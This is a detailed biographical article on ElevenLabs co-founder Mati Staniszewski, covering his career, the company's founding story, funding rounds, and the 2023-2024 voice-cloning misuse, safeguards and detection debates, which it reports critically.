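# Mati Staniszewski: from Palantir to co-founding and leading ElevenLabs

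## Education and early career, to 2021

Mateusz "Mati" Staniszewski is a Polish entrepreneur who co-founded the voice AI company ElevenLabs in 2022 and is its chief executive. ElevenLabs makes software that generates speech, music and sound effects. It also makes voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations and carry out tasks such as answering customer calls. In September 2026 the company had 800 staff and models covering more than 90 languages, according to ElevenLabs (2026), and investors valued it at $22 billion.

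Its core technology is text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice. While a chatbot repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, a speech model like those at ElevenLabs predicts the next sounds, and it has to take account of later words to get the tone right. In Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a podcast interview with one of his investors, Staniszewski gave the example of the line "What a wonderful day", which a narrator would read brightly unless the next words were "I said sarcastically".

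Voice cloning means making a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice from recordings of it. In the design Staniszewski described, the model takes two inputs, the text and a representation of a voice, and combines them into one performance. The engineers had the model learn which characteristics of a voice mattered, instead of specifying that it should record the speaker's sex or age.

A funding round is a sale of new shares to investors. Rounds are named in order, starting with pre-seed, then Series A, B, C and so on. A company's valuation is the worth of the whole company at the price investors pay per share. If investors pay $10 million for new shares that amount to a tenth of a company, its valuation is $100 million, though it receives only $10 million.

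### Warsaw and Imperial College

Staniszewski was born in 1995. In a February 2023 newsletter interview, Warm Intro's *Mati Staniszewski (#047)*, he said he comes from a town just outside Warsaw, though some profiles give Warsaw itself as his birthplace. He moved to the city for high school and joined the International Baccalaureate class at Copernicus, a bilingual school. Universities in many countries accept the International Baccalaureate diploma in place of a national school-leaving exam.

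Piotr Dąbkowski, his future co-founder, was in the same class. Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that they took all the same subjects and got to know each other in mathematics lessons, which both loved. They began sitting together, then spending time together outside school, and were still best friends fifteen years later.

Both went on to British universities. Staniszewski read mathematics at Imperial College London, where he also set up Mathscon, a student conference on aspects of the subject that degree courses tend to leave out. He told Warm Intro that it was his "first true start-up experience" and the first student-led mathematics conference in the UK, though nobody else seems to have checked the latter claim. He managed a team of 20, found speakers, planned workshops and arranged the logistics for 300 people. His fondest memories include learning poker mathematics with the professional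 player Liv Boeree and discussing the geometry of everyday life with Conrad Wolfram, who campaigns for computer-based mathematics teaching.

The conference continued after he finished his degree. In late 2018 its organisers used *Mathscon*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, to advertise a main event at Imperial the following February and smaller ones at University College London, Warwick and Bath. By then they were also offering a £1,000 grant, and their recent programme had included the science writer Simon Singh and a panel on the question "Is God a mathematician?" The article is publicity, so it isn't good evidence of the event's quality, but it does show that other students could take over what Staniszewski's team had started.

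### Opera Software and BlackRock

Staniszewski then worked for Opera Software, the Norwegian maker of the Opera web browser, the investment company BlackRock, and Palantir, in that order. He was at Palantir from about 2018 to 2022, but the dates of the two earlier jobs are unclear. A student born in 1995 who took a three-year degree at the usual age would have finished in 2016 or 2017, so he probably spent no more than two years at Opera and BlackRock combined.

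Staniszewski barely mentions Opera in accounts of his career. SXSW London's *Mati Staniszewski*, a speaker biography from 2025, has one sentence on it, which says he began his career there. He left Opera out when he described his career on another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Scaling AI Rocketships*. He said the clear paths for a mathematics graduate were finance or consulting, and "I chose finance." He most likely omitted Opera because the job was short.

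Staniszewski joined the Portfolio Analytics Group at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which invests money for pension funds, insurers and other clients. The group was part of a division called BlackRock Solutions. Portfolio analytics means calculating what a set of investments contains and how it would behave if, say, interest rates rose. BlackRock does this with its own software, Aladdin, which it also sells to other institutions.

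According to his SXSW London biography, Staniszewski helped develop product models and launch Aladdin Wealth, a version of the system for banks and advisers who manage individuals' money. He was a recent graduate in a very large firm, and no public account describes how much he contributed to the launch. He saw the company adapt software from its own trading floors for outsiders with different needs, a problem he met again in his next job.

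### What a deployment strategist does

Palantir is an American company whose software combines an organisation's scattered data so that staff can search it and act on it. Its customers include armed forces, hospitals and manufacturers. It was an unfashionable place to work when Staniszewski arrived. One engineer, who joined the London office in 2015 and stayed for eight years, recalled in nabeelqu.co's *Reflections on Palantir* that people saw it as "spy tech" and that protesters regularly gathered outside the office. Milder critics dismissed it as a consultancy pretending to be a software company.

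That second criticism had some basis, because Palantir sent a large part of its staff to work inside its customers' organisations, including Staniszewski, who was a deployment strategist. A Palantir job advertisement from February 2025 describes the role's duties, but it postdates his time there and concerns American manufacturing customers, so it is a guide only to the general type of work, not to what he did himself.

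The job begins when a customer suspects that better use of its data would solve a problem. The strategist sits with the customer's analysts on site to learn which questions they need to answer and what their biggest problems are, then looks for datasets that bear on those problems. Forward deployed engineers, the programmers whom Palantir also places with customers, work with the strategist to join the datasets into a pipeline that supplies a steady flow of usable data. The strategist and the customer then build procedures for each group of users to work with that data. The strategist trains the users, checks that the software is making a difference to their work, and presents the results to everyone from analysts to top executives. Finally, the strategist returns to Palantir and joins the product engineers and designers for a while to help them build the lessons from the customer's site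 into the software that every customer gets.

A deployment strategist at Palantir may arrive before anyone knows what the product should be and has to stay to find out whether it works, whereas a salesperson usually has a finished product and can move on once the customer signs. The job still involves some selling, including demonstrations for new customers and scouting for work in new industries. It also involves some coding, and Palantir asks applicants for experience with tools such as Python or SQL, but engineers take the lead in building prototypes.

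Palantir has code names for the two kinds of staff. *The FDE Model* (Peregian Digital Hub, 2026) summarizes an explanation by Bob McGrew, a former Palantir executive, in which "Echo" teams learn the customer's field and manage the account, while "Delta" teams build prototypes fast. Palantir filed its advertisement for a deployment strategist under Echo, so Staniszewski presumably belonged there too. The boundary may have been loose in practice. According to the engineer at nabeelqu.co, Palantir disliked titles and more or less everyone was a "forward deployed engineer".

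The same engineer's first big assignment gives a better idea of the work than any list of duties. It was at Airbus in Toulouse, and it meant a year of working in the factory four days a week alongside the people who built the planes. The Airbus chief executive had told the team that his biggest problem was speeding up production of the A350 airliner. So they gathered work orders, missing parts and quality faults, which had sat in separate systems, into one interface where workers could tick off jobs, see what other teams were doing and look up how someone had fixed a similar fault before. Production went up fourfold, and the engineer gives the software part of the credit. (The engineer also owns Palantir shares.)

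Other assignments went less well because departments guarded their data. On some trial projects of eight to twelve weeks, the team spent nearly the whole time getting access to it. Much of the skill was in winning the trust of people who had no particular reason to help.

### What Staniszewski took from Palantir

There is no comparable account of Staniszewski's work at Palantir, and none of his projects or customers there are public. The available information comes from short official biographies, which differ in how senior they make him sound. SXSW London's biography describes him as "overseeing large-scale implementations" in the public and private sectors. Deutsche Telekom's *Mati Staniszewski*, from 2026, describes him as working with governments and Fortune 500 companies. ElevenLabs' *Mati Staniszewski* is the most modest, stating that he "embedded with enterprises and governments" to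 help them deploy new technology. Palantir is often secretive about its customers, so the lack of detail is unsurprising, but it means outsiders cannot judge how good he was at the job.

Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that at Palantir he learned an employee could immerse themselves in a customer's problem, understand it, bring it back and build the product from there. He called this his "first glimpse into how to build something from scratch".

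He said this when asked what would have happened had he started his company at 21 or 22, as many founders now do. He thought it would have been hard. He would still have had Dąbkowski, whom he counted as the one advantage, but he would not have known how to approach the first customers, and as a student he "didn't even know the world of entrepreneurship existed". That seems slightly inconsistent with his description of Mathscon as a start-up, though he may only have come to see the conference that way later. The most important reason he gave was that at 21 the two friends would probably have picked another idea, because they would not yet have understood the problem that ElevenLabs set out to solve.

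He is almost certainly right that it would have been a different company, and Palantir is only part of the reason. Staniszewski turned 22 in 2017, the year Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He has said this was the paper that made clear to him what was possible. Even a founder with plenty of customer experience would have struggled to build the ElevenLabs product before the paper came out, or for some time after.

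There is a stronger case that Palantir influenced how Staniszewski runs his company than that it influenced what the company makes. The engineer at nabeelqu.co argues that working at Palantir trains founders, because hiring, sales and fundraising are all negotiations and because staff who work closely with customers have to learn a new industry's language quickly. The engineer cites Y Combinator, the American start-up programme, where former Palantir staff usually outnumber former Google staff in each intake even though Google has about fifty times as many employees. Some of that must be because Palantir attracted people who already meant to start companies, as the engineer did. Staniszewski had no such plan, if he remembers correctly, so he is a slightly better example of the training effect than most.

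Palantir makes a similar pitch to recruits. Fortune (2026) quoted an advertisement in which the company likened its forward deployed engineers' responsibilities to "those of a startup CTO". The model was still mostly confined to Palantir when Staniszewski did his version of the work, but other technology firms, including ElevenLabs, have since copied it. Employers now advertise forward deployed engineering jobs at a median salary of more than $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers.

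### Dąbkowski's path

Dąbkowski studied engineering at Oxford and completed a Master of Philosophy at Cambridge in 2017. Like Staniszewski, he started out at Opera Software, then worked at Google and at Tessian, a London company that used machine learning to catch dangerous or misdirected emails. The two friends had begun building small projects together at weekends. According to Forbes' *AI's Inner Voice* (2025), Staniszewski was still at Palantir when he teamed up with Dąbkowski, then an engineer at Google.

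## The film dubbing story and the founding of ElevenLabs, 2021 to 2022

Staniszewski usually explains why he and Dąbkowski went into voice technology with a story about Polish television, where a single narrator, called a lektor, reads all the dialogue of foreign films in Polish over the audible original soundtrack. The two friends became interested in audio through a software project, which the short version of the story omits. In that version, they grew up with the lektor, hated it and set out to fix it. This implies that Poles in general dislike the lektor, which is only partly true.

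### How a lektor works

Profiles in English tend to call the lektor "dubbing", but dubbing replaces a film's dialogue with translated speech. It normally uses a separate actor for each character, and the translator looks for words that match the lip movements on screen. A lektor, usually a man, reads the translation over the original soundtrack, which is turned down. He starts a moment after each actor, tries to finish a moment before, and reads every character in the same even tone. Viewers can still hear the actors underneath, so in principle they can follow his translation and pick up the feeling from the original voices.

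The lektor has less time than the actors did, so the translator has to cut. Sepielak and Matamala (2014), in *Synchrony in the voice-over of Polish fiction genres*, compared the English and Polish dialogue in samples from four films. In a quarrel from Woody Allen's *Whatever Works*, the Polish version omits "you imbecile", a false start and one entire reply. When the same character rants about the state of the world, he links its horrors with nine "and"s. The lektor's version has only one, which keeps the information but makes the man sound much calmer. Mazur and Chmiel, in *Polish voice-over of "In excelsis Deo"*, found that translation had shortened the text of an episode of the American political drama *The West Wing* by 31 percent.

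Staniszewski's explanation for why Poland does this is "I guess it was a communist thing that stuck". The practice did begin under communism. Polish television first showed foreign films in their cinema versions, with subtitles that viewers could barely read on small screens. In 1959 it bought 94 French and English-language films for itself, ruled out subtitles and dubbing as too expensive, and settled on one voice. According to *Voice-over country?* (Flis and Szarkowska, 2024), dubbing still had a golden age in Poland in the 1960s and 1970s, and the lektor became television's default only in the 1980s, when money was short.

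Habit and thrift don't fully explain why the lektor lasted. After communism fell, the French-owned broadcaster Canal Plus tried to bring back dubbing for adult films and series, but failed artistically and commercially. Cinemas hardly ever used a lektor. According to Culture.pl, they mostly show foreign films with subtitles and keep dubbing largely for children.

### Do Poles think it's terrible?

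"Ask any Polish person and they will tell you it's terrible," Staniszewski said of the lektor in Forbes' *How a Tiny Polish Startup Became the Multi-Billion Dollar Voice of AI* (2025). In earlier polls, however, more than half of respondents preferred it. Flis and Szarkowska cite a 2002 poll in which 50.2 percent of Poles preferred the lektor, 43.4 percent dubbing and 8.1 percent subtitles, which 72.1 percent named as the method they liked least. A BBC study found 52 percent for the lektor. In a November 2009 poll of viewers by the television channel AXN, 63 percent of 2,622 votes went to the lektor and the rest to subtitles, according to naEKRANIE (2009), a Polish entertainment site. The AXN voters were self-selected, but the result agrees with the other two.

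The evidence that supports him is newer and comes from young people. A survey by the media agency Wavemaker, which the same site covered in 2020 in *Ilu Polaków ogląda seriale w sieci?*, found that people watching series online still chose the lektor most often, but 40 percent of those aged 16 to 24 preferred subtitles. In Flis and Szarkowska's survey of nearly 1,300 adults, 79.6 percent liked subtitles best and 12.8 percent the lektor, though the two were almost equally popular among those aged 43 to 58. The respondents' average age was under 28, two thirds lived in cities of more than half a million people, and most were students or graduates. The researchers warn against applying the figures to the whole population.

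Staniszewski, a graduate from the Warsaw area then in his late twenties, was very typical of that sample. He is probably describing his friends' views accurately, but his claim is wrong about Polish people as a whole, and even those who prefer something else don't necessarily find the lektor terrible. Some of Flis and Szarkowska's respondents choose subtitles when concentrating and the lektor when doing housework or watching with parents who find reading tiring. Sepielak and Matamala quote a 1991 description of the practice as an "egregious hangover from the Communist system", then point out that Polish television still uses it and viewers accept it.

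Only 7.6 percent of the 2024 study's respondents liked dubbing best. Young Poles who reject the lektor mostly want to hear the original actors, so a company offering them ordinary dubbing might have struggled. Staniszewski and Dąbkowski instead wanted to keep the actor's own voice and delivery and change only the language.

### Several versions of one beginning

Staniszewski gave his fullest account of how they arrived at the idea to Sequoia Capital. In early 2021 he and Dąbkowski spent a weekend building a program that analysed how people spoke and suggested improvements. Late that year Dąbkowski was about to watch a film with his girlfriend, who spoke no English, so they put it on in Polish. This reminded the two friends of the narration they had grown up with, and they decided that technology would soon make it unnecessary, which Staniszewski called "more of the a-ha moment".

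Official biographies place the film-watching earlier, in the founders' childhood. Slush, a Finnish start-up conference, describes them in its biography as childhood friends who watched poorly dubbed American films together and "revisited the idea" after starting their careers. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in ElevenLabs, also writes in *How ElevenLabs Is Making Voice AI More Human* (2025) that they often watched such films while growing up near Warsaw.

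In his February 2023 interview with Warm Intro, the earliest of these accounts, he said the two had first built an accent detector, which "matured into our idea for automating dubbing". He said the idea stuck "maybe" because they both knew the pain of bad voice-overs. He didn't mention the film evening. Forbes starts the story with an AI public-speaking coach, which the pair realised could also do away with the lektor. *The Voice of AI* (Bajaj and Siegel, 2026), a Stanford business school case, describes the company as growing out of a weekend coding project.

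Most of this is consistent. The accent detector and the speaking coach were probably the same program, or two stages of it, though Staniszewski hasn't said so. The founders recognised the problem from what they had watched as children, and the film evening got them thinking about it in late 2021. The speech project taught them how well software could already transcribe speech, generate it, and work out who is talking when, all of which an automatic film translator would need to do.

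The Slush version is harder to fit in because it implies that the founders had the idea when they were young and came back to it. In the fuller accounts, they had it as adults. According to Air Street Press' *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier* (2025), a write-up of his talk at a London AI conference, Staniszewski said of the lektor that "we just accepted it", which suggests that the founders were not yet planning to replace it. The two also met in high school, so they could have watched films together as teenagers but not as small children.

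His accounts also differ on what led the founders to pursue dubbing. In 2023 he said the idea grew out of the software, and gave the films as a possible reason it appealed to them. In his later interview with Sequoia Capital, he described the film evening as the turning point. The earlier version deserves more weight on this point because he gave it little more than a year after the events, and founders' stories tend to get neater with retelling. The evening may well have happened, since a short newsletter interview could easily have left it out.

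### Leaving their jobs

The other weekend projects had nothing to do with speech. One was a recommendation algorithm that showed the user a few items, then chose the next set to be more like the one they picked. The friends put it online. Another tried to measure the risk of cryptocurrencies during one of the early booms, a problem similar to Staniszewski's old work at BlackRock. He said that project was "very hard" and didn't fully work.

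By May 2022, according to Forbes, Staniszewski and Dąbkowski had pooled their savings and left Palantir and Google to work on ElevenLabs full time. Some profiles date the company to January of that year. Both dates could be right, since founders often start a company months before they quit their jobs. Dąbkowski led the research and Staniszewski became chief executive.

The founders have given several explanations of the name. Salesforce Ventures lists the Apollo 11 moon landing, the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, in which a guitarist owns an amplifier that goes up to 11, and the number's "great divisibility". Since 11 is prime, the last presumably refers to the test for multiples of 11, in which you alternately subtract and add a number's digits and check whether the result is a multiple of 11. (For 2,728, 2 − 7 + 2 − 8 gives −11, so 2,728 is a multiple of 11.) Other accounts connect the name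 with 11 November, Poland's Independence Day. All of these could be true, and two mathematically minded Poles may simply have liked a number with so many associations.

### The first $2 million

Raising money was slow. The most detailed account is Video Highlight's *ElevenLabs CEO/Co-Founder, Mati Staniszewski*, a machine-written interview summary that needs some caution because it misnames his co-founder as "Petra". It says they approached 30 to 50 investors, and most turned them down because voice AI looked like a niche. That view was fairly common in early 2022. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and crypto and the metaverse had most of the attention, according to Air Street Press.

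An American accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares, made the founders an offer. They refused it because they thought they could build something more valuable on their own. This was a gamble, because by then they were using their savings to pay for staff and the chips that train AI models.

ElevenLabs raised its pre-seed round in the third quarter of 2022. Credo Ventures, a Czech firm, led the round, and Concept Ventures of London joined. They invested about $2 million at a valuation of $9 million. According to the interview summary, that valuation included the new money, which would give the investors roughly 22 percent of the company. The summary also lists an 11 percent stake for the first investor, which would fit if that investor supplied half the cash. Staniszewski later called the round "life-changing". It paid for new staff and more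 computing power, including a small data centre. The company made two hires at this stage and still had five people when he spoke to Warm Intro in February 2023.

The founders waited until January 2023 to announce the funding round, alongside Eleven v1, the company's first text-to-speech model (ElevenLabs, 2026). According to the interview summary, Staniszewski believed a funding announcement does more good when there is a product to go with it.

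### What the YouTubers wanted

The founders still planned to translate videos, and the obvious first customers were video makers, so they emailed samples to more than a thousand YouTubers. Air Street Press describes the response as "crickets", with about five people interested. The interview summary gives a reply rate of 15 percent, which would be at least 150 replies, so perhaps most of those replies were refusals. Some people doubted that automatic dubbing could work at all.

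In the conversations that followed, creators had little interest in putting their videos into other languages. They wanted to fix a badly spoken line without recording it again, hear how a script would sound before they performed it, or have clean narration for a video. All of these needed text-to-speech that sounded like a person who understood the words, but not translation.

Narration was also easier to build than dubbing. An automatic dubbing system has to transcribe the original, work out who said what, translate it, speak the result in the right voices and fit it to the picture, and a mistake at any stage spoils the later ones. For narration, the customer supplies a finished text and the software only has to read it well. The founders had already tried to assemble a dubbing system from existing technology and been disappointed, so they would have had to improve the speech generation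 anyway. Like the lektor they disliked, their narration software would begin with one voice reading everything, but with much more expression.

### A model that reads ahead

Before building anything, the founders looked at the text-to-speech products on the market. According to Salesforce Ventures, the founders concluded that none sounded human enough, gave users enough control or would work at scale. Dąbkowski decided to start from scratch.

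By Staniszewski's account, the founders came across Tortoise-tts, an open-source model, in 2022, when they were already some way into building the company. He told Sequoia Capital that its copies of voices were "incredible", although it was unstable. The model showed that what they were attempting was feasible.

Their own model had to handle lines like "What a wonderful day" when the surrounding text shows that the speaker is being sarcastic. A system that processes only the sentence itself gets the tone wrong and probably stresses the wrong word. A transformer can do better because it weighs each word against the others in a passage, so a nearby "sarcastically" can change how "wonderful" sounds. Staniszewski said the company applied transformers to speech together with diffusion, a technique in which a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce the result.

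Preparing the training data also took a lot of work. A language model can learn from text as it stands, but high-quality recordings are scarcer and often lack an accurate transcript. Transcripts almost never record how the speaker said something, such as the emotion or a sigh between words. The company built its own transcription system and had people label recordings by hand. Speech models were smaller than language models and needed less computing power, so a clever design could help the company compete with richer rivals despite its modest budget.

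### The author and the text box

In late 2022 the founders let a limited group of users, many of them authors, try the model. The test version's text box held only about a tweet's worth of text, but one author used it to turn his entire book into audio by pasting it in piece by piece, downloading each recording and stitching them together. If the limit was 280 characters, an 80,000-word novel would have required around 1,600 recordings.

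The author then uploaded the result to an audiobook platform that banned AI narration. The moderators thought the reader was human and approved it, and listeners gave it good reviews. Staniszewski tells this story often and with obvious pleasure, but he doesn't name the author or the book, so nobody outside the company can check it. He also says little about the author breaking the platform's rules.

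The author's audiobook was still better evidence of demand than anything the YouTubers had provided. He had put up with a very tedious process to make something the product wasn't designed for, and he came back with other authors who wanted it too. Air Street Press quotes Staniszewski as recalling that he thought, "Oh damn, we might be onto something." Around the same time, the company published a blog post about a model that could laugh, and more than a thousand people joined the waiting list overnight, according to the interview summary.

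## Public launch, misuse and the first large investments, 2023 and 2024

ElevenLabs released its text-to-speech and voice cloning tools as a public beta on 23 January 2023, the day it announced its pre-seed round, according to Harrison Dupré in *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. Anyone could sign up, upload about a minute of clean speech and have the cloned voice read whatever they typed. Within a week, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for trolling, were making cloned celebrity voices say vile things.

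Joseph Cox of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found clips from Sunday 29 January in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's reads from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's makes racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One post that collected such clips linked to the ElevenLabs beta, which suggested but did not prove that they were made with it. Reporters then tried the software for The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023), cloning voices in seconds and making a fake President Biden announce an invasion of Russia. A clip of a fake Bill Gates claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS soon followed, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023).

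The Verge found plenty of harmless memes among what 4chan users made, and clones of video game characters and YouTubers were particularly popular. But users also shared guides to finding sample recordings and getting around the limits on free use.

### Adding safeguards

On Monday 30 January, the company tweeted about a "Crazy weekend" and acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It asked users about three ideas, which International Business Times quoted: requiring payment details or full identification before anyone cloned a voice, making users prove they had the right to a voice by reading out a set text, or withdrawing the cloning tool and checking every request by hand. By Wednesday it had chosen a version of the first. Free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, and the company would ban accounts that people reported for harmful content.

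ElevenLabs said from the start that it could trace any generated file to the user who made it. Tracing doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it lets the company find and ban someone afterwards. Requiring a payment card makes an account much easier to connect to a real person, though it doesn't stop a determined troll. Dąbkowski described the combination in TIME's *Piotr Dabkowski* as "like using a gun that is connected to the internet".

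The company also introduced voice verification, which requires users to speak given phrases within a short time to show that the voice in the uploaded recordings is their own. Charlie Warzel (2024), a writer for *The Atlantic*, had to do this several times to clone his voice. In January 2024 Staniszewski described verification as a condition of high-quality cloning (Wanat, 2024, *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs lands $80m from a16z and Sequoia*). Quick clones from a short sample apparently did not require it.

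ElevenLabs released its detection tool, the AI Speech Classifier, in June 2023. It scanned an uploaded clip for characteristics of speech from the company's models and gave the likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs. The company claimed at the time that the classifier was more than 99 percent accurate on unmodified audio and more than 90 percent accurate on clips with compression or added echo. It warned that further editing would lower the accuracy.

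A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. ElevenLabs' later documentation, *AI speech classifier*, separately reports 99 percent precision (the share of flagged files that came from ElevenLabs) and 80 percent recall (the share of ElevenLabs files that the tool flags) for unmodified files. So a positive result was strong evidence, but the tool missed one in five unmodified ElevenLabs files.

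### Two funding rounds in seven months

The scandal doesn't seem to have deterred investors. On 20 June 2023, in the same press release that announced the classifier, ElevenLabs (2023) announced a $19 million Series A round. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the entrepreneur Daniel Gross, and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also took a seat on the board, led the round. Credo and Concept invested again. Smaller investors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Three companies whose businesses use a lot of voices also bought shares: the games developer Embark Studios, the audiobook company Storytel and the video maker TheSoul Publishing.

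The money was for research and for products aimed at publishing, games, entertainment and conversational software. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in *Investing in ElevenLabs* that game designers could afford actors only for the main characters, which left the others silent. Synthetic voices would let those characters speak without taking work from actors. This argument is weaker for audiobooks and advertisements, which people already voiced.

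By then ElevenLabs had more than a million registered users, who had generated over ten years of audio. That averages about five minutes each, so many must have tried it once or twice and left. The company promised a dubbing tool by the end of the year. By January 2024 it offered automatic dubbing in 29 languages, a product based on Staniszewski and Dąbkowski's original idea.

The $80 million Series B followed on 22 January 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, Friedman and Gross led again, and Sequoia Capital, Smash Capital, SV Angel, BroadLight Capital and Credo joined them. The round valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion. *Another AI unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) gives the 2023 valuation as $100 million, citing the database PitchBook. If the new valuation included the new money, the Series B investors got about 7 percent of the company, roughly a third of the share that the pre-seed investors had got for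 $2 million.

The company had grown from five employees to 40 in a year. Its users had generated over 100 years of audio, and they included employees at 41 percent of Fortune 500 companies, according to the announcement FinSMEs carried. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a company would presumably count if just one employee had an account.

Staniszewski told Wanat that most of the new money would go to research and hiring, with some for the sales team, industry-specific products, and safety. He pitched ElevenLabs as a company focused on audio. Other start-ups usually didn't do their own research, he said, and audio was "priority number seven or 20" for the big technology companies. He considered OpenAI the main competitor.

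### The Biden robocall

On the day ElevenLabs announced the Series B, the New Hampshire attorney general's office gave Bloomberg a recording of an automated call in which a fake President Biden urged people to skip that week's primary and save their votes for November. Murphy, Metz and Bergen ran the recording through the ElevenLabs classifier, which put the likelihood that it was synthetic or from ElevenLabs at 2 percent (*Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, 2024).

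Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded instead that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. Its researchers removed the background noise and silences, split the rest into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. When the Bloomberg reporters ran Pindrop's cleaned recording through ElevenLabs' classifier, the result rose to 84 percent. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also thought ElevenLabs was the likely source, though his opinion adds slightly less evidence because he too used the company's classifier.

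The innocent explanation for the first result is that the classifier needed the raw file, and people had only a recording of a phone call, which had lost much of the detail. But people who receive suspicious calls will never have the raw file, so the tool was least reliable in one of the cases where they most needed it.

ElevenLabs told Bloomberg that it couldn't comment on specific incidents. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the company had traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski on tackling deepfakes, working with Disney and raising $101m* (Wanat, 2024) reported that six months later, the company had still never admitted that its software made the call. Staniszewski said of that year's deepfakes in general, "Even when sometimes we're associated with these cases, it's not us," and refused to discuss particular ones.

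He may have been right about some of them. A video on X that July claimed that a call from Biden to Kamala Harris was an ElevenLabs fake, and the company denied it. His remark is hard to reconcile with the robocall, though, because Pindrop's analysis and the reported suspension make it very likely that the audio came from ElevenLabs. The attorney general had opened an investigation, which is a plausible legal reason for silence.

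### Blocked voices and watermarks

After the robocall, the company introduced "no-go voices", a system meant to detect and block attempts to clone certain politicians' voices. It first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the block failed in the outlet's tests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, ran a broader test that spring, shortly before the European elections. Huo (2024) reported in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* that its researchers tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six popular tools. ElevenLabs blocked all five Americans and Britons but cloned Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. The other five tools cloned all eight. ElevenLabs replied that there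 was "further work to be done". By the autumn it was blocking the cloning of hundreds of politicians' and celebrities' voices, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024).

According to a later notice on its page, the classifier did not reliably recognise audio from the company's v3 model, and ElevenLabs now calls it a "legacy tool" that works only on older models. Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* that the company adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, in June 2026. The classifier estimated from a clip's sound whether ElevenLabs had generated it, whereas SynthID adds an inaudible pattern to the audio during generation, which a detector then looks for. Fletcher, writing for the company in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, claims that the watermark survives trimming, compression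 and changes of speed.

The new detector checks for the watermark first and uses the old classifier if it finds none, because audio from before the change has no watermark. Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October 2026. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as companies whose watermarks Google's detector can read, but does not list ElevenLabs. Anyone with a suspicious clip may therefore need to try both detectors.

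### How much could one company do?

Staniszewski accepted that the problem was partly his. He told Wanat in July 2024 that a company with growing influence "has responsibility on how this technology is distributed", and he had told Bloomberg in January that five of his 40 staff worked on content moderation. But he thought there were limits to what one firm could do. People could already clone voices with open-source software, or with commercial products from countries that he said "don't really care about the data or the rules".

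His argument is serious because someone who runs open-source software on their own computer has no account to ban. If ElevenLabs had closed its cloning tool, fraudsters would probably have moved to another one, while legitimate users would have lost something valuable. One customer Staniszewski was proud of, a lawyer who had lost her voice to cancer, used the software to make her cases in court. Safeguards also cost money and annoy customers, which gives careless companies an advantage over careful ones, so Staniszewski wanted governments to create a "level playing field". That July, ElevenLabs endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI in campaign advertising. The nonprofit's test also supports his argument, since ElevenLabs was the only one of the six companies whose tool blocked anybody.

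At a London conference in April, he had suggested "watermarking what's real content" as well as what AI makes, according to *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content* (Sloan, 2024). His example was Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, whom someone had imitated in a fake clip the previous November. If Khan watermarked his messages, listeners could verify that they were really his. This would help even against forgers whose software adds no watermark. But listeners would have to learn to doubt unmarked recordings, most of which would be real for a long time.

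Warzel's May 2024 article in The Atlantic makes the case against Staniszewski. The magazine was an ElevenLabs customer and used its voices to read some stories aloud. Warzel questioned Staniszewski about abuse of the technology for half an hour in London, then again by phone. He found him thoughtful and apparently sincere, but was still dissatisfied. Staniszewski predicted "a cat-and-mouse game" and said the public needed to know that the technology existed, which Warzel considered a weak defence against a large volume of fakes.

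Hany Farid, who researches deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told Warzel that the safeguards were "half-assed" because the company had added them only after the harm. He called the launch "reckless" and thought a much safer one had been possible, though "less effective for them". Meta and OpenAI had also built voice tools but had so far declined to make them widely available. Staniszewski believed he couldn't wait, and told Warzel that if ElevenLabs did not get ahead of the big companies in research within two or three years, competing with them would be very hard. Warzel doubted whether good intentions matter much in such a race.

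Farid is right about the launch. The company listed its possible safeguards the day after the clips appeared on 4chan and chose the payment rule two days later, so it could surely have had the rule in place on 23 January. The open-source argument is also weaker for early 2023. Tortoise-tts already existed, but it was unstable, and the trolls went to ElevenLabs because it was fast, free and good. Staniszewski's argument was stronger by 2024, because people could choose among several convincing tools, some with hardly any controls.

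He also told Bloomberg that "Ninety-nine percent of use cases we are seeing are in a positive realm". Even if that was accurate, it's only mildly reassuring, because one percent of 100 years of audio is a year, and the segments Pindrop analysed from the Biden call came to about 39 seconds.

### Training data and the narrators' lawsuit

Staniszewski was much less forthcoming about the recordings that ElevenLabs used to train its models. When Wanat asked, he said that there were research elements that affected quality and that "we decided that it's better not to share". Rivals could learn something from a list of training data, but people could also use it to find out whether their voices were included.

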